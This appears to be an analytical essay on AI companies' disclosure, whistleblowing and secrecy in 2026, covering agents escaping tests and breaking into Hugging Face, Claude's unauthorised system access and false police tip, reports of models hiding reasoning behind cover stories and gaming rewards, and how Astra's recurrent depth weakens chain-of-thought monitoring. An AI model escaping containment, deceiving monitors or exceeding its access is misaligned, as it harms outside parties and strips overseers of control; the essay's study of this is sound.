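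Anthropic told the police about the incident 81 days after its model sent them a false homicide tip, but it probably did not know about the tip for most of that time. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) relays a TechCrunch report that Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months after the model sent it. If so, Anthropic knew about it for at most 19 days before telling the police. The public heard two days after the police did.

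Anthropic did not name the organisations in its report, saying that they had asked not to be named and that naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems. The Philadelphia police then identified themselves and publicly criticised the company. Anthropic's decision to tell the department what had happened therefore mattered more than its decision not to name it, because once the department knew, it could speak for itself. Hugging Face had also spoken publicly before OpenAI did. An incident with a victim outside the company is harder to keep quiet than one that stays inside it. Senator Andy Kim raised the concern at the September hearing that many incidents involving AI agents might never become public.

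### Late detection, investigation and choice

A company may be slow to tell the public about a problem because it hasn't noticed it, is still investigating, or has decided to keep quiet. Outsiders see only silence in all three cases, but the dates the companies have given help to distinguish them.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company noticed | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|
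| OpenAI's agents use the internet without permission | From late May 2026 | Late May (one team) | August |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | July 2026 | 19–20 July | 21 July |
| Claude gains access to an outside system | January 2026 | August | 9 September |
| Claude sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July 2026 | Probably after mid-September | 9 October |

Anthropic detected the January incident late. In July it searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work, found three cases in which Claude had entered real systems without authorisation, and disclosed them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had wanted to publish quickly and that its search had missed some transcripts. The company found the January incident, the fourth, while collecting material for METR. It then searched about 481 million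 transcripts and found no others as serious. If Anthropic had waited for the larger search, the public would have heard about the first three cases later. It is better to publish early and correct the account afterwards, as long as the company says the first version may be incomplete.

Freedom to speak would not have helped in January, because employees can't disclose an incident that nobody has noticed. Better monitoring would have helped, and companies choose how much monitoring to do. OpenAI already had a system for monitoring models' written reasoning but did not run it on the tests that led to the break-in. The company says its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. A company that doesn't monitor a test can truthfully say it knew of no problem, which is a reason to ask what it was monitoring as well as what it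 knew.

The need to investigate justifies some delay, because early reports are often wrong and can blame the wrong party. It is a good reason for the missing numbers in OpenAI's first statement, which the company published a day after discovering the connection. It is a weaker reason for leaving out the May observations. OpenAI may have needed weeks to understand what they meant, but it could have said sooner that it was looking into earlier signs.

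In May, one team at OpenAI knew that agents had reached the internet, but the leaders who restarted the tests apparently did not, so it can be too simple to say that "the company knew". A 90-day deadline starting in late May would have expired in late August, almost exactly when OpenAI published its report and after the agents had broken into Hugging Face. A quick warning to the right people inside OpenAI, or permission for the team to stop the tests, would have protected Hugging Face better than a right to publish three months later.

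Deliberate silence is hardest to prove from outside, because companies rarely disclose a decision to withhold information. Jones's case comes closest to proof, since by his account Microsoft knew about his concerns, told him to delete a public statement of them and never explained why. The German website could be another example if OpenAI did block its agents from using it in June. A company could easily rebut such a suspicion by publishing when its staff first noticed an incident, when its leaders heard about it and when the company told the people affected.

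## What happens when staff speak about models that are not yet released?

The public learns about an unreleased model only from the company or its staff, unless the model harms somebody outside the company. Staff who speak about the model can't give the public much to check without revealing confidential information.

### OpenAI's Q* and the letter to the board

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within days. On 22 November Reuters, citing two unnamed people, reported that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board before the dismissal about a discovery they said could threaten humanity. Reuters connected the letter with a project called Q* (pronounced "Q star"). A new model with vast computing power could reportedly solve mathematical problems at the level of grade-school pupils.

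Chatbots on sale at the time could already solve many such problems, but they were unreliable at questions with only one right answer. Some people at OpenAI reportedly hoped that a model that could reason its way to correct answers would improve quickly and eventually help with scientific research.

Reuters had not seen the letter and could not verify what the model could do. OpenAI declined to comment, but one source said it had acknowledged both the project and a letter in a message to staff. OpenAI's spokesperson said the message had only alerted staff to media stories, without confirming them. The Verge then reported, citing its own source, that the board had never received such a letter and that research progress had played no part in the dismissal. A week later Altman said only that the story was an "unfortunate leak", which suggests the project was real but doesn't settle whether the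 letter existed.

The research turned out to be important. In July 2024 Reuters reported that Q* had become a project called Strawberry, and in September, ten months after the leak, OpenAI released the resulting model, o1. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to teach o1 to reason at length before answering. It said o1 solved 83% of the problems in a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 13% for its earlier model, GPT-4o.

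The evidence is weaker for the claim that Q* contributed to Altman's dismissal. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal, and according to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the cause was a breakdown in trust, not worries about safety or the pace of development. The summary is not conclusive, because OpenAI commissioned the review and never published it in full. But no director has publicly given Q* as the reason.

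The public learned from the leak that something was happening, but very little about what it was. People guessed at the rest, sometimes wildly. Altman had also hinted at the research himself the day before his dismissal, when he told a business summit that he had been in the room for a major discovery within the previous few weeks. As with Google and LaMDA, an executive could talk publicly about something that other staff could mention only anonymously.

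### What the board knew about ChatGPT

When an employee takes a worry to the board, the directors may not already know the basic facts. In May 2024 Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, said on a podcast that OpenAI had not told the board in advance about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said. She must have meant the outside directors, because Altman and two other company leaders were also on the board.

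OpenAI's new chair, Bret Taylor, replied that the company was disappointed Toner kept returning to these issues, and he cited the WilmerHale review. Altman said he disagreed with her recollection of events. OpenAI could also argue that the launch had seemed minor. ChatGPT added a chat window to a model closely related to ones customers could already use, and staff did not expect it to become so popular.

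That is a reasonable excuse for not asking the board's permission, but a weaker one for not telling it, because directors can't judge whether a launch is minor if they don't know about it. If Toner is right, a letter from researchers may sometimes be the only warning that outside directors get, which makes such letters more valuable. It also means an employee like Ana, whose model can identify anonymous writers, shouldn't assume that the board has considered the matter just because it is silent.

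### A post about Grok 3

Staff can get into trouble over an unreleased model even if they say almost nothing about it. In February 2025 Benjamin De Kraker, who worked at Elon Musk's AI company xAI, posted a personal ranking of AI models for writing code. He put xAI's Grok 3 below several OpenAI models and noted that this was only his expectation, since Grok 3 was not out yet. By his account, xAI told him to delete the post or lose his job, saying that even acknowledging Grok 3 revealed confidential information. He resigned and left the post up.

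xAI does not appear to have given its side publicly. It could have argued that readers would treat an employee's ranking as a leaked test result, however clearly he labelled it as an opinion, and that a lukewarm ranking just before a launch could cost it customers. But Musk had already been promoting Grok 3. That same week he told an audience in Dubai that in xAI's own tests it was outperforming every released model he knew of. Musk was drawing on real test results, which are normally more confidential than an engineer's opinion.

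The public lost little, because xAI released Grok 3 within days and anyone could then compare it with its rivals. The demand may have had more effect on De Kraker's colleagues, who saw how little an employee had to say to risk being fired.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several frontier companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They also wrote that competition made it hard for any company to slow down alone. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone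 to slow down yet.

Mowshowitz reprinted the letter the next day in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, when it had 1,224 signatures. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, put the number at more than 1,300 by September. An early count found 546 signers from Anthropic (9.8% of its workforce), 350 from OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 from Google and its DeepMind laboratory (1.9%), with the percentages based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. These figures can't show how many employees disagreed with the letter, because people may not have signed for other reasons, such as never having been asked.

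The companies supported the letter. Anthropic endorsed it, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several other founders signed it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and chief research officer, Mark Chen, signed too. OpenAI said AI development might at some point become so fast that the world would need to pace it, and that the company hoped to contribute to work on the tools.

It was easy for the companies to agree. The signers wanted the government to solve a problem that the companies said they could not solve alone, and any limits would apply to their rivals too. The letter also contained no information about any particular unreleased model. It is good evidence that many employees, including very senior ones, were worried about the speed of progress, but it can't show what they would say if their employers objected.

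Winning so much support also affected the wording. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, accused the signers of "softpedaling". He objected, for example, that "address emerging risks" could mean either dealing with today's badly behaved models or preventing the end of civilisation. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but thought the ambiguity was deliberate and wise, because it let people with different views of the danger sign.

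Some signers spoke more bluntly in their own statements. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Gao's colleague Micah Carroll thought an indefinite ban on AI development might become necessary. Geoff Penington, also at OpenAI, used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, but now rather wished they were harder. Penington's remark was a hint about what staff were seeing, but it contained nothing rivals could copy.

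Jason Wolfe, another OpenAI employee, came closest to discussing secrecy by calling for more openness about training, internal deployment and the pace of progress, because the public can't make democratic decisions without the necessary information. OpenAI's staff could therefore argue publicly for disclosure under their own names, even though their contracts prevented them from disclosing the information themselves.

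### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Six weeks later, on 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pre-training. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but believed that no rival would act responsibly and that they therefore had to be first. He wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives expressed fear in private but chose sensible-sounding words for the press. He thought a temporary ban on improving models might be needed, and he urged other researchers to demand different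 conditions.

Most of his three years had been at OpenAI. He had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his equity there would have vested, according to an interview with Axios the next day (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*). The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, repeats another outlet's claim that he joined in July, which would mean about ten weeks at most. By either count, he had little time to see how Anthropic made decisions.

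Sceptics think AI companies talk about danger partly to make their products seem all-powerful, as Fortune (2026) noted. Coxon insisted that his warning was not a "marketing stunt" and said that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned equity in OpenAI, but since he had accused OpenAI too, that gave him a financial reason to keep quiet.

Several people still at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its work on alignment (making models pursue the goals that people intend), wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade and added that Anthropic had no plan that was clearly on track to align superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that the more senior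 employees were more worried.

These replies were stronger evidence than the resignation. Hubinger had the relevant expertise, was in a position to know Anthropic's plans, and could have lost a senior job by saying this. But the 10% figure is a personal estimate, and it was not especially new. Nolan points out that in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question specified a loss of control.

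Anthropic told CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, according to paddo, and OpenAI declined to comment to three news outlets. Then Amodei, who had just published an essay arguing that the industry should slow down, told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that an extra year or two spent on alignment could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". Although the two men agreed about the danger, Amodei did not want to halt training, whereas Coxon was willing to consider a ban.

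Other chief executives, including Altman and Musk, called for a slower pace within days of the resignation. Coxon may have hurried them, but he can't have been the only cause. Amodei had signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July, and two days before Coxon's posts Pachocki had written in favour of voluntary slowing and binding rules.

### Did Coxon reveal any secrets?

Coxon's posts consisted almost entirely of judgements. He did not name an unreleased model, describe a training technique, publish a test result or quote a document. When he told Mills that models often detect when someone is testing them, the companies had already discussed this publicly. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he worried that pressure to race would make it do so in future.

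His remark about executives' private fears comes closest to confidential information. He was reporting what people had said inside the companies, which a very broad NDA might cover. But he gave no names or dates, and Hubinger and Marks confirmed the general point themselves. By early October, Anthropic had warned of "existential risks to humanity" in its filing for a stock market listing, according to a headline in The Straits Times. This shows that the company was willing to mention the possibility to investors, but not how likely it thought extinction was, because companies tend to list every conceivable risk in such filings.

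Since 2024 both of Coxon's employers have dropped one-sided non-disparagement terms from their standard agreements. Neither he nor the companies appear to have published his contracts, but the companies' public promises suggest that he could criticise them but not reveal their secrets, unless he had negotiated something unusual. His posts fit within those limits, and nobody has reported that either company threatened him.

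Coxon gave up his unvested Anthropic equity, as does anyone who leaves before the vesting date. Daniel Kokotajlo faced harsher terms in 2024, when OpenAI's papers put equity he had already earned at risk. Coxon's experience suggests that the changes after that dispute reduced the financial risk of criticism, at least for people willing to leave. But former employees who are free to express alarm still can't support it with confidential evidence.

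### The reaction in Washington and New York

By 13 September Coxon's first post had 169 million views, according to paddo, about 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024. Views count how often a post appears on a screen, so far fewer people may have read it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, noted that others had given similar warnings before. paddo thought this one drew more attention because colleagues had confirmed it. Public anxiety after the Hugging Face break-in must have helped too, and an exclusive in the Wall Street Journal, published 18 minutes before the posts, may have as well. People often arrange press coverage before an announcement, though some critics found the timing suspicious.

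*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action. Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bill to require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Among Republicans, Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session of Congress, and Nathaniel Moran wanted careful rules that would let AI flourish. An anonymous senior Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

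Coxon got a great deal of attention in Congress, but it is harder to identify a decision that he changed. Reuters' *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) called the reaction broader than the response to earlier warnings from AI company staff, partly because it drew in lawmakers who rarely took strong positions on AI. Some of the proposals were older than the resignation. Senator Ted Cruz mentioned a bill he was writing with Senate Majority Leader John Thune, who had said in July that he had been working on it "for quite a while". The House had only four working days left before the November elections, and its Republican leaders gave no sign of treating the matter as urgent.

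On 5 October he testified before the New York City Council at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin. The witness list also included Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind. The Straits Times reported in *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had agreed to send representatives after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them. Chen (2026) reported in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* that Menin also invited current and former staff to come forward "either on the record or confidentially". The council was considering a proposal to pay whistleblowers a share of any fines.

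Coxon told the council that on the current path humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI, and that this could end in extinction. He said the companies had a start-up mindset of moving fast, breaking things and fixing them later. He had been less harsh in September, when he told Mills he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead. The two statements are compatible if he thinks building such systems at this speed is reckless even when a company follows its own rules. He does not seem to have given the council an example of Anthropic breaking a rule.

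Menin asked each company's representative to estimate the risk of catastrophe. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she didn't know and that it didn't matter whether the answer was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was acceptable. *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) reported that Menin called this "flippant at best". Dwyer had a point, since nobody can measure such a probability and a precise figure could mislead. But the council could have asked for facts the company had, such as how many times its unreleased models had escaped during tests.

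Dwyer also said OpenAI should not train models unless it could make "an extremely strong case" that people could keep them under control.

### Anonymous reports of models too dangerous to release

Seven weeks later, on 24 November, Mills published the report about unreleased models that were hard to contain. It was based on more than two dozen unnamed sources. They said that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest models could be safely released, and that recent advances in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research had shocked researchers. They also said that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

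The sources described two problems. In reinforcement learning, a more capable model can find more ways to earn its reward without doing what the tests were meant to encourage, and it may get around a safety restriction if that earns a higher score. Researchers also rely on reading a model's written reasoning, but the most advanced models reportedly sometimes hid that reasoning or replaced it with a "cover story". One researcher thought that models smarter than people would be able to trick them, and that many existing safety methods would then stop working.

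Mills gave no test data to support these claims. Having many sources still helps, because a reporter is less likely to be misled by one angry or confused employee. But how much it helps depends on where the sources got their information. Suppose 25 people each test a model separately, and each has a one in five chance of misjudging it. The chance that most of them are wrong is less than one in 1,000. If all 25 heard about a single test from the same colleague, the chance that they are all wrong is still one in five. Readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

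Even if all two dozen sources worked at OpenAI or Anthropic, they would also be only about 0.2% of the companies' roughly 16,000 employees, going by the LinkedIn figures from July. They could still be right about what the tests found, since very few people may have access to the results.

The phrase "difficult, if not impossible, to contain" could describe very different findings. In 1,000 attempts, a model might escape three times from a deliberately weakened test environment, or 300 times from a secure one. The first might worry specialists, while the second could be a reason to stop using the model immediately. To tell which had happened, an outsider would need to know how many tests the company ran, how often the model escaped, and how secure the environment was. Companies could publish this information without explaining how to build the model or repeat the escape.

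Public evidence supports some of the claims better than others. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years, so the company almost certainly had models far more capable than its public ones. The Hugging Face break-in had shown that an unreleased OpenAI model could get out of a test environment and attack another company. It did not show that the newer models were harder to contain or that their written reasoning was deceptive, so those claims depended more heavily on the unnamed sources.

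Sources may also have had mixed motives. Those who feared that executives would put profit first may have hoped publicity would delay a release. But news that a company has models too powerful to sell can also impress investors, and Anthropic had recently listed its shares on the stock market. The claims could still be true, but these possible motives are reasons to want the figures.

In reply, OpenAI pointed to its new safety requirements. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company's responsibility began in training and included its own use of models. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had already delayed pre-training for a recent model to improve security.

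Neither reply, as Mills quoted it, denied that the models were hard to contain. This only weakly supports the sources, because companies often avoid discussing unreleased products. But if the sources were right about OpenAI's models, the company should have had trouble meeting the standard Dwyer had set in October. OpenAI might answer that a model that escapes a test environment is still under control because other safeguards would stop it. That could be true, but after Hugging Face the public would need to see the results before relying on that claim.

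## Why did OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers in 2026?

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. The three denied this and wrote an open letter, which was mainly about the company's work with outside evaluators and its ability to monitor its most advanced models. A month earlier, somebody had leaked news of a technique in OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, that could make monitoring harder.

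### How recurrent depth works

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time. To produce each one, it passes information through a stack of layers that each do a small amount of computation. Researchers call how far a model can think in one pass through the layers its "depth" (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Even the best models can't solve a complicated problem in a single pass, so they write down an intermediate result, read it back and continue, as a person does with a long sum. These notes are called the model's chain of thought.

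The notes also help people supervise the model. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that a transformer can pass results from its upper layers back to its lower ones only as text. A model that needs many steps to plan something harmful therefore has to write some of the plan down, usually in language that people can read. Models that exploited flaws in their training tasks have written things like "Let's hack", and an automated monitor can search for such lines. Monitorability is how far people can follow a model's reasoning in this way.

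A model with recurrent depth runs some of its layers more than once before it writes anything. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each of which can do one step of reasoning. A problem that takes 1,000 steps would require ten passes, and the model would write nine notes before the answer. If it ran every layer twice, it would do 200 steps in each pass and write only four notes. A monitor would then have four places to read an interim result instead of nine. Real models don't reason in such neat steps, but the effect is similar.

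The second run uses the same layers as the first, so the model gets deeper without getting bigger. It can also finish a problem with fewer notes, which take computing time to write. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, reported that OpenAI used the technique in part of Astra, while many businesses were complaining about the cost of the best models. Some researchers fear that competition will push companies further, until models think in "neuralese", reasoning that stays inside the model where people can't follow it.

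### The leak and OpenAI's own disclosure

On 1 September, two days before Astra's launch, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* described the technique, citing an anonymous person who knew how OpenAI had developed the model. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, wrote that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, thought the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, noted that investigators had relied on the models' chains of thought to reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face. Several experts worried less about Astra than about rivals copying the technique and taking it further.

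OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, answered on X the next day. He did not deny that Astra used recurrent depth, but he and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited it to keep the model's reasoning legible. He also wrote that Astra's depth was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023 that could do little in a single pass.

That figure is more reassuring for long tasks than for short ones. In the example above, a monitor would still have 499 notes to read from a task of 100,000 steps, down from 999, but a task of 150 steps would leave none, down from one. Depth also doesn't measure how much a model achieves in each step. Greenblatt wrote that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition maths problems "entirely in its head".

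OpenAI published its own findings when it launched Astra on 3 September. The model card reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability from earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI added in its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* that such models could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly tests in which researchers had told the model to try. It had found no sign of Astra hiding its reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, so it thought the risk might be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Overall, Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break security and safety restrictions.

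A new model can break rules less often than an old one and still commit more violations that go undetected. Suppose the old model breaks a rule in 10 out of 10,000 tasks and monitors catch nine of the violations. If the new model breaks a rule in only four out of 10,000 tasks but monitors catch two, undetected violations rise from one to two. A company can't count the violations it misses, so outsiders need to know how well its monitors work as well as how often they raise an alarm.

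The LessWrong post *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* reports that OpenAI attributed little or none of the decrease to recurrent depth, but doubts this assessment. Research that OpenAI published in November gives some support to both views. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that models can do more without written reasoning when pre-training makes them better at predicting text, or when their architecture is changed in certain ways. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can also make a model better at controlling what its chain of thought shows. Some decline would therefore probably have occurred without recurrent depth, though recurrent depth may have added to it.

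In December, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) presented more evidence that better prediction makes models harder to monitor, and urged every frontier company to publish figures on this effect in its own models, as OpenAI had done.

### What they had agreed in 2025

Many of the people arguing about Astra had already agreed, in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, on what a company in OpenAI's position should do. The paper had roughly forty authors, including Pachocki, Greenblatt, OpenAI's chief research officer Mark Chen, and all three researchers OpenAI later dismissed. Of the three, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang then worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Mikita Balesni worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models.

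The paper urged developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and methods in system cards, and weigh them when deciding whether to train or release a model. It also suggested that a company releasing a model with a new architecture and no monitorable chain of thought could explain that decision in the system card.

OpenAI followed the main recommendation by publishing unflattering results on the day of the launch. But the public first heard about recurrent depth from the leak. Academics had already published similar ideas, so the valuable secret was that OpenAI had made the technique work in a frontier model. Knowing this could help a competitor, whereas the monitorability results gave rivals nothing to copy. If the source wanted to warn people that Astra was harder to monitor, the leak did so only two days before OpenAI did, and it also revealed a commercial secret. But the source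 may not have known what OpenAI was going to publish.

Pachocki thought the report could do harm. He wrote that he wanted to "prevent a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting", according to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). A rival that wrongly believes OpenAI has given up readable reasoning may give it up too. But even an accurate report that recurrent depth makes models cheaper would tempt rivals, and OpenAI created that temptation by using the technique. The company could also have prevented some of the confusion by publishing Astra's depth before the story leaked.

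The European Union's AI Office may have learned more than the public did, because OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. TNW notes that signatories must send the office a report on each model by the time it goes on the market, with five random samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation.

Three days after the launch, Pachocki (2026) described in *An Alien Mind* a night in mid-2023 when he and a colleague had just seen results that convinced them they could train models to reason. They wondered "how to alert people to the significance of this". OpenAI did not release o1 until more than a year later. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes Pachocki as also acknowledging in the essay that OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring chains of thought was "progressively diminishing".

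On 9 September Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI to ask how it had assessed the effect of recurrent depth on oversight and why it had released a model it knew was better at evading monitors. He quoted OpenAI's disclosure that Astra was "less monitorable" and cited a post on X by Korbak, who still worked at OpenAI, as the source. OpenAI had already published the finding.

### The dismissals and the open letter

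The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October. The researchers were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). OpenAI said at the time that the three had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*, 2026).

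Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the technical point of contact for METR and Redwood Research. Balesni also worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. According to the letter, she had coined the term "pacing", which "Pacing the Frontier" used in July.

OpenAI apparently knew what the three researchers wanted before they went public. It told NPR that an unnamed research leader had sent staff a memo on 7 October saying that the company "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations and did not dismiss people for raising concerns. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three posted their letter on X the next day.

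The three addressed their four-page letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee and two advisory groups. They wrote that talk about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They asked OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models, to keep its promise to let outside assessors work inside the company, and to protect open discussion between its safety researchers and others. They denied giving The Information the concerns about Astra and denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR.

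OpenAI replied on X the next day that "a thorough investigation" had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company also said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

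### The reasons each side gave

Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. OpenAI told him he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR. He wrote that talking to METR was his job, and that the company gave no details of what he had said or when and put nothing in writing.

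Balesni said that in his exit call OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property. He denied ever sharing any. The letter says he took care "to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them". He called the official reason a pretext and believed OpenAI had dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. He invited the company to write to them with any specific concerns.

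Wang's case was different. She said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting work, and when she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department never finished doing so. That explains why she still had access, but it doesn't show whether she opened any messages after she stopped needing them. If she did, OpenAI could have a serious complaint against her that is unrelated to safety. IT records should show when she asked for her access to be removed and when she last opened the inbox.

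OpenAI's statements were more general. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, and it did not link the dismissals to METR. It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. The NPR statement implies that work with evaluators was part of the reason, which fits what Korbak and Balesni say they were told. The other mishandling could involve the executive's email, in which case Korbak might be right that METR was the only reason anybody gave him.

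Korbak and Balesni may still have broken other rules and left this out, or OpenAI may have disliked their views and looked for a rule they had broken. By 9 October, neither side had published the investigation's findings, the policy or the messages in question. Korbak and Balesni may have been unable to, since the messages presumably belonged to OpenAI and contained confidential information.

OpenAI also had reasons not to publish the details. Discussing a personnel matter in public carries the usual risks, and publication might have exposed the secrets the company was trying to protect. But neither reason justifies withholding the details from the employees, who already know what they wrote. OpenAI could also have let someone independent of the managers involved read the messages and report whether they broke the policy.

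### When does talking to METR become a leak?

Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks he should not have been in contact with METR at all, but he could still have told METR too much. For example, a bank employee appointed to answer an auditor's questions may not be allowed to hand over every customer's account records.

Suppose Ana, the engineer whose model can identify anonymous writers, becomes her company's contact for METR. Its evaluators ask how the model does it, and she thinks a secret training technique explains it. Emailing them a description of the technique is part of her job if the company lets her share anything relevant to the evaluation, but it breaches policy if she needs approval for each disclosure and hasn't got it. METR may be equally trustworthy in both cases, and the information equally useful to it.

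The public therefore needs to know what OpenAI's procedure said before it can judge Korbak, and OpenAI called its policies "clear" without quoting them in its public replies. The whole dispute may depend on a few details:

- whether OpenAI approved each disclosure to METR or only the general subjects;
- whether permission to discuss the Hugging Face attack also covered Astra's architecture;
- whom Korbak was supposed to ask when he was unsure.

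OpenAI's staff also had an informal rule. In 2024 Joshua Achiam, a researcher there, wrote that people at the leading AI companies had always been free to warn publicly about AI's dangers, with "just one red line", which was not to break trust by sharing confidential information. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quoted Achiam's comment, doubted that this was the only red line. The rule could not have guided Korbak much, because METR can't investigate an incident properly without seeing confidential information, and Korbak needed to know which confidential information he could share.

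He was also sharing it in a tense month. In early September, according to Blumenthal, researchers OpenAI had relied on for the Hugging Face investigation publicly warned that Astra's design could make such investigations harder. Greenblatt's employer, Redwood Research, was one of the two groups that had seen OpenAI's records. OpenAI may have wondered whether its critics had learned more about Astra than it had meant to tell them. All three dismissed employees had also written the 2025 paper with people from METR and Redwood. Such ties make staff more likely to give evaluators frank answers, but also more likely to say too much. None of this is evidence that the three employees said too much, and anyone could have read about Astra's design in the press by then.

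An employee with this job will probably break a rule eventually. Suppose someone sends METR 600 messages during an investigation and breaks a rule in one message in 500, on average. The chance of at least one breach is about 70%, and the chance of two or more is about a third. An investigator who reads all the messages will therefore often find that a careful person broke the rules more than once. OpenAI would have a much stronger case if it could show that the breaches were deliberate or serious, or that it had dismissed employees outside the safety team for similar ones.

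### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024

Wang wrote that the three were "not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances". The closest precedent is the 2024 dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the superalignment team that Jan Leike co-led. Aschenbrenner later gave his side on a podcast, which Mowshowitz summarised.

Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI was not protecting its model weights and technical secrets well enough against spies, especially Chinese ones. After a major security incident, he sent the memo to the board. Human resources gave him an official warning for doing so and told him that worrying about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party was racist and unconstructive.

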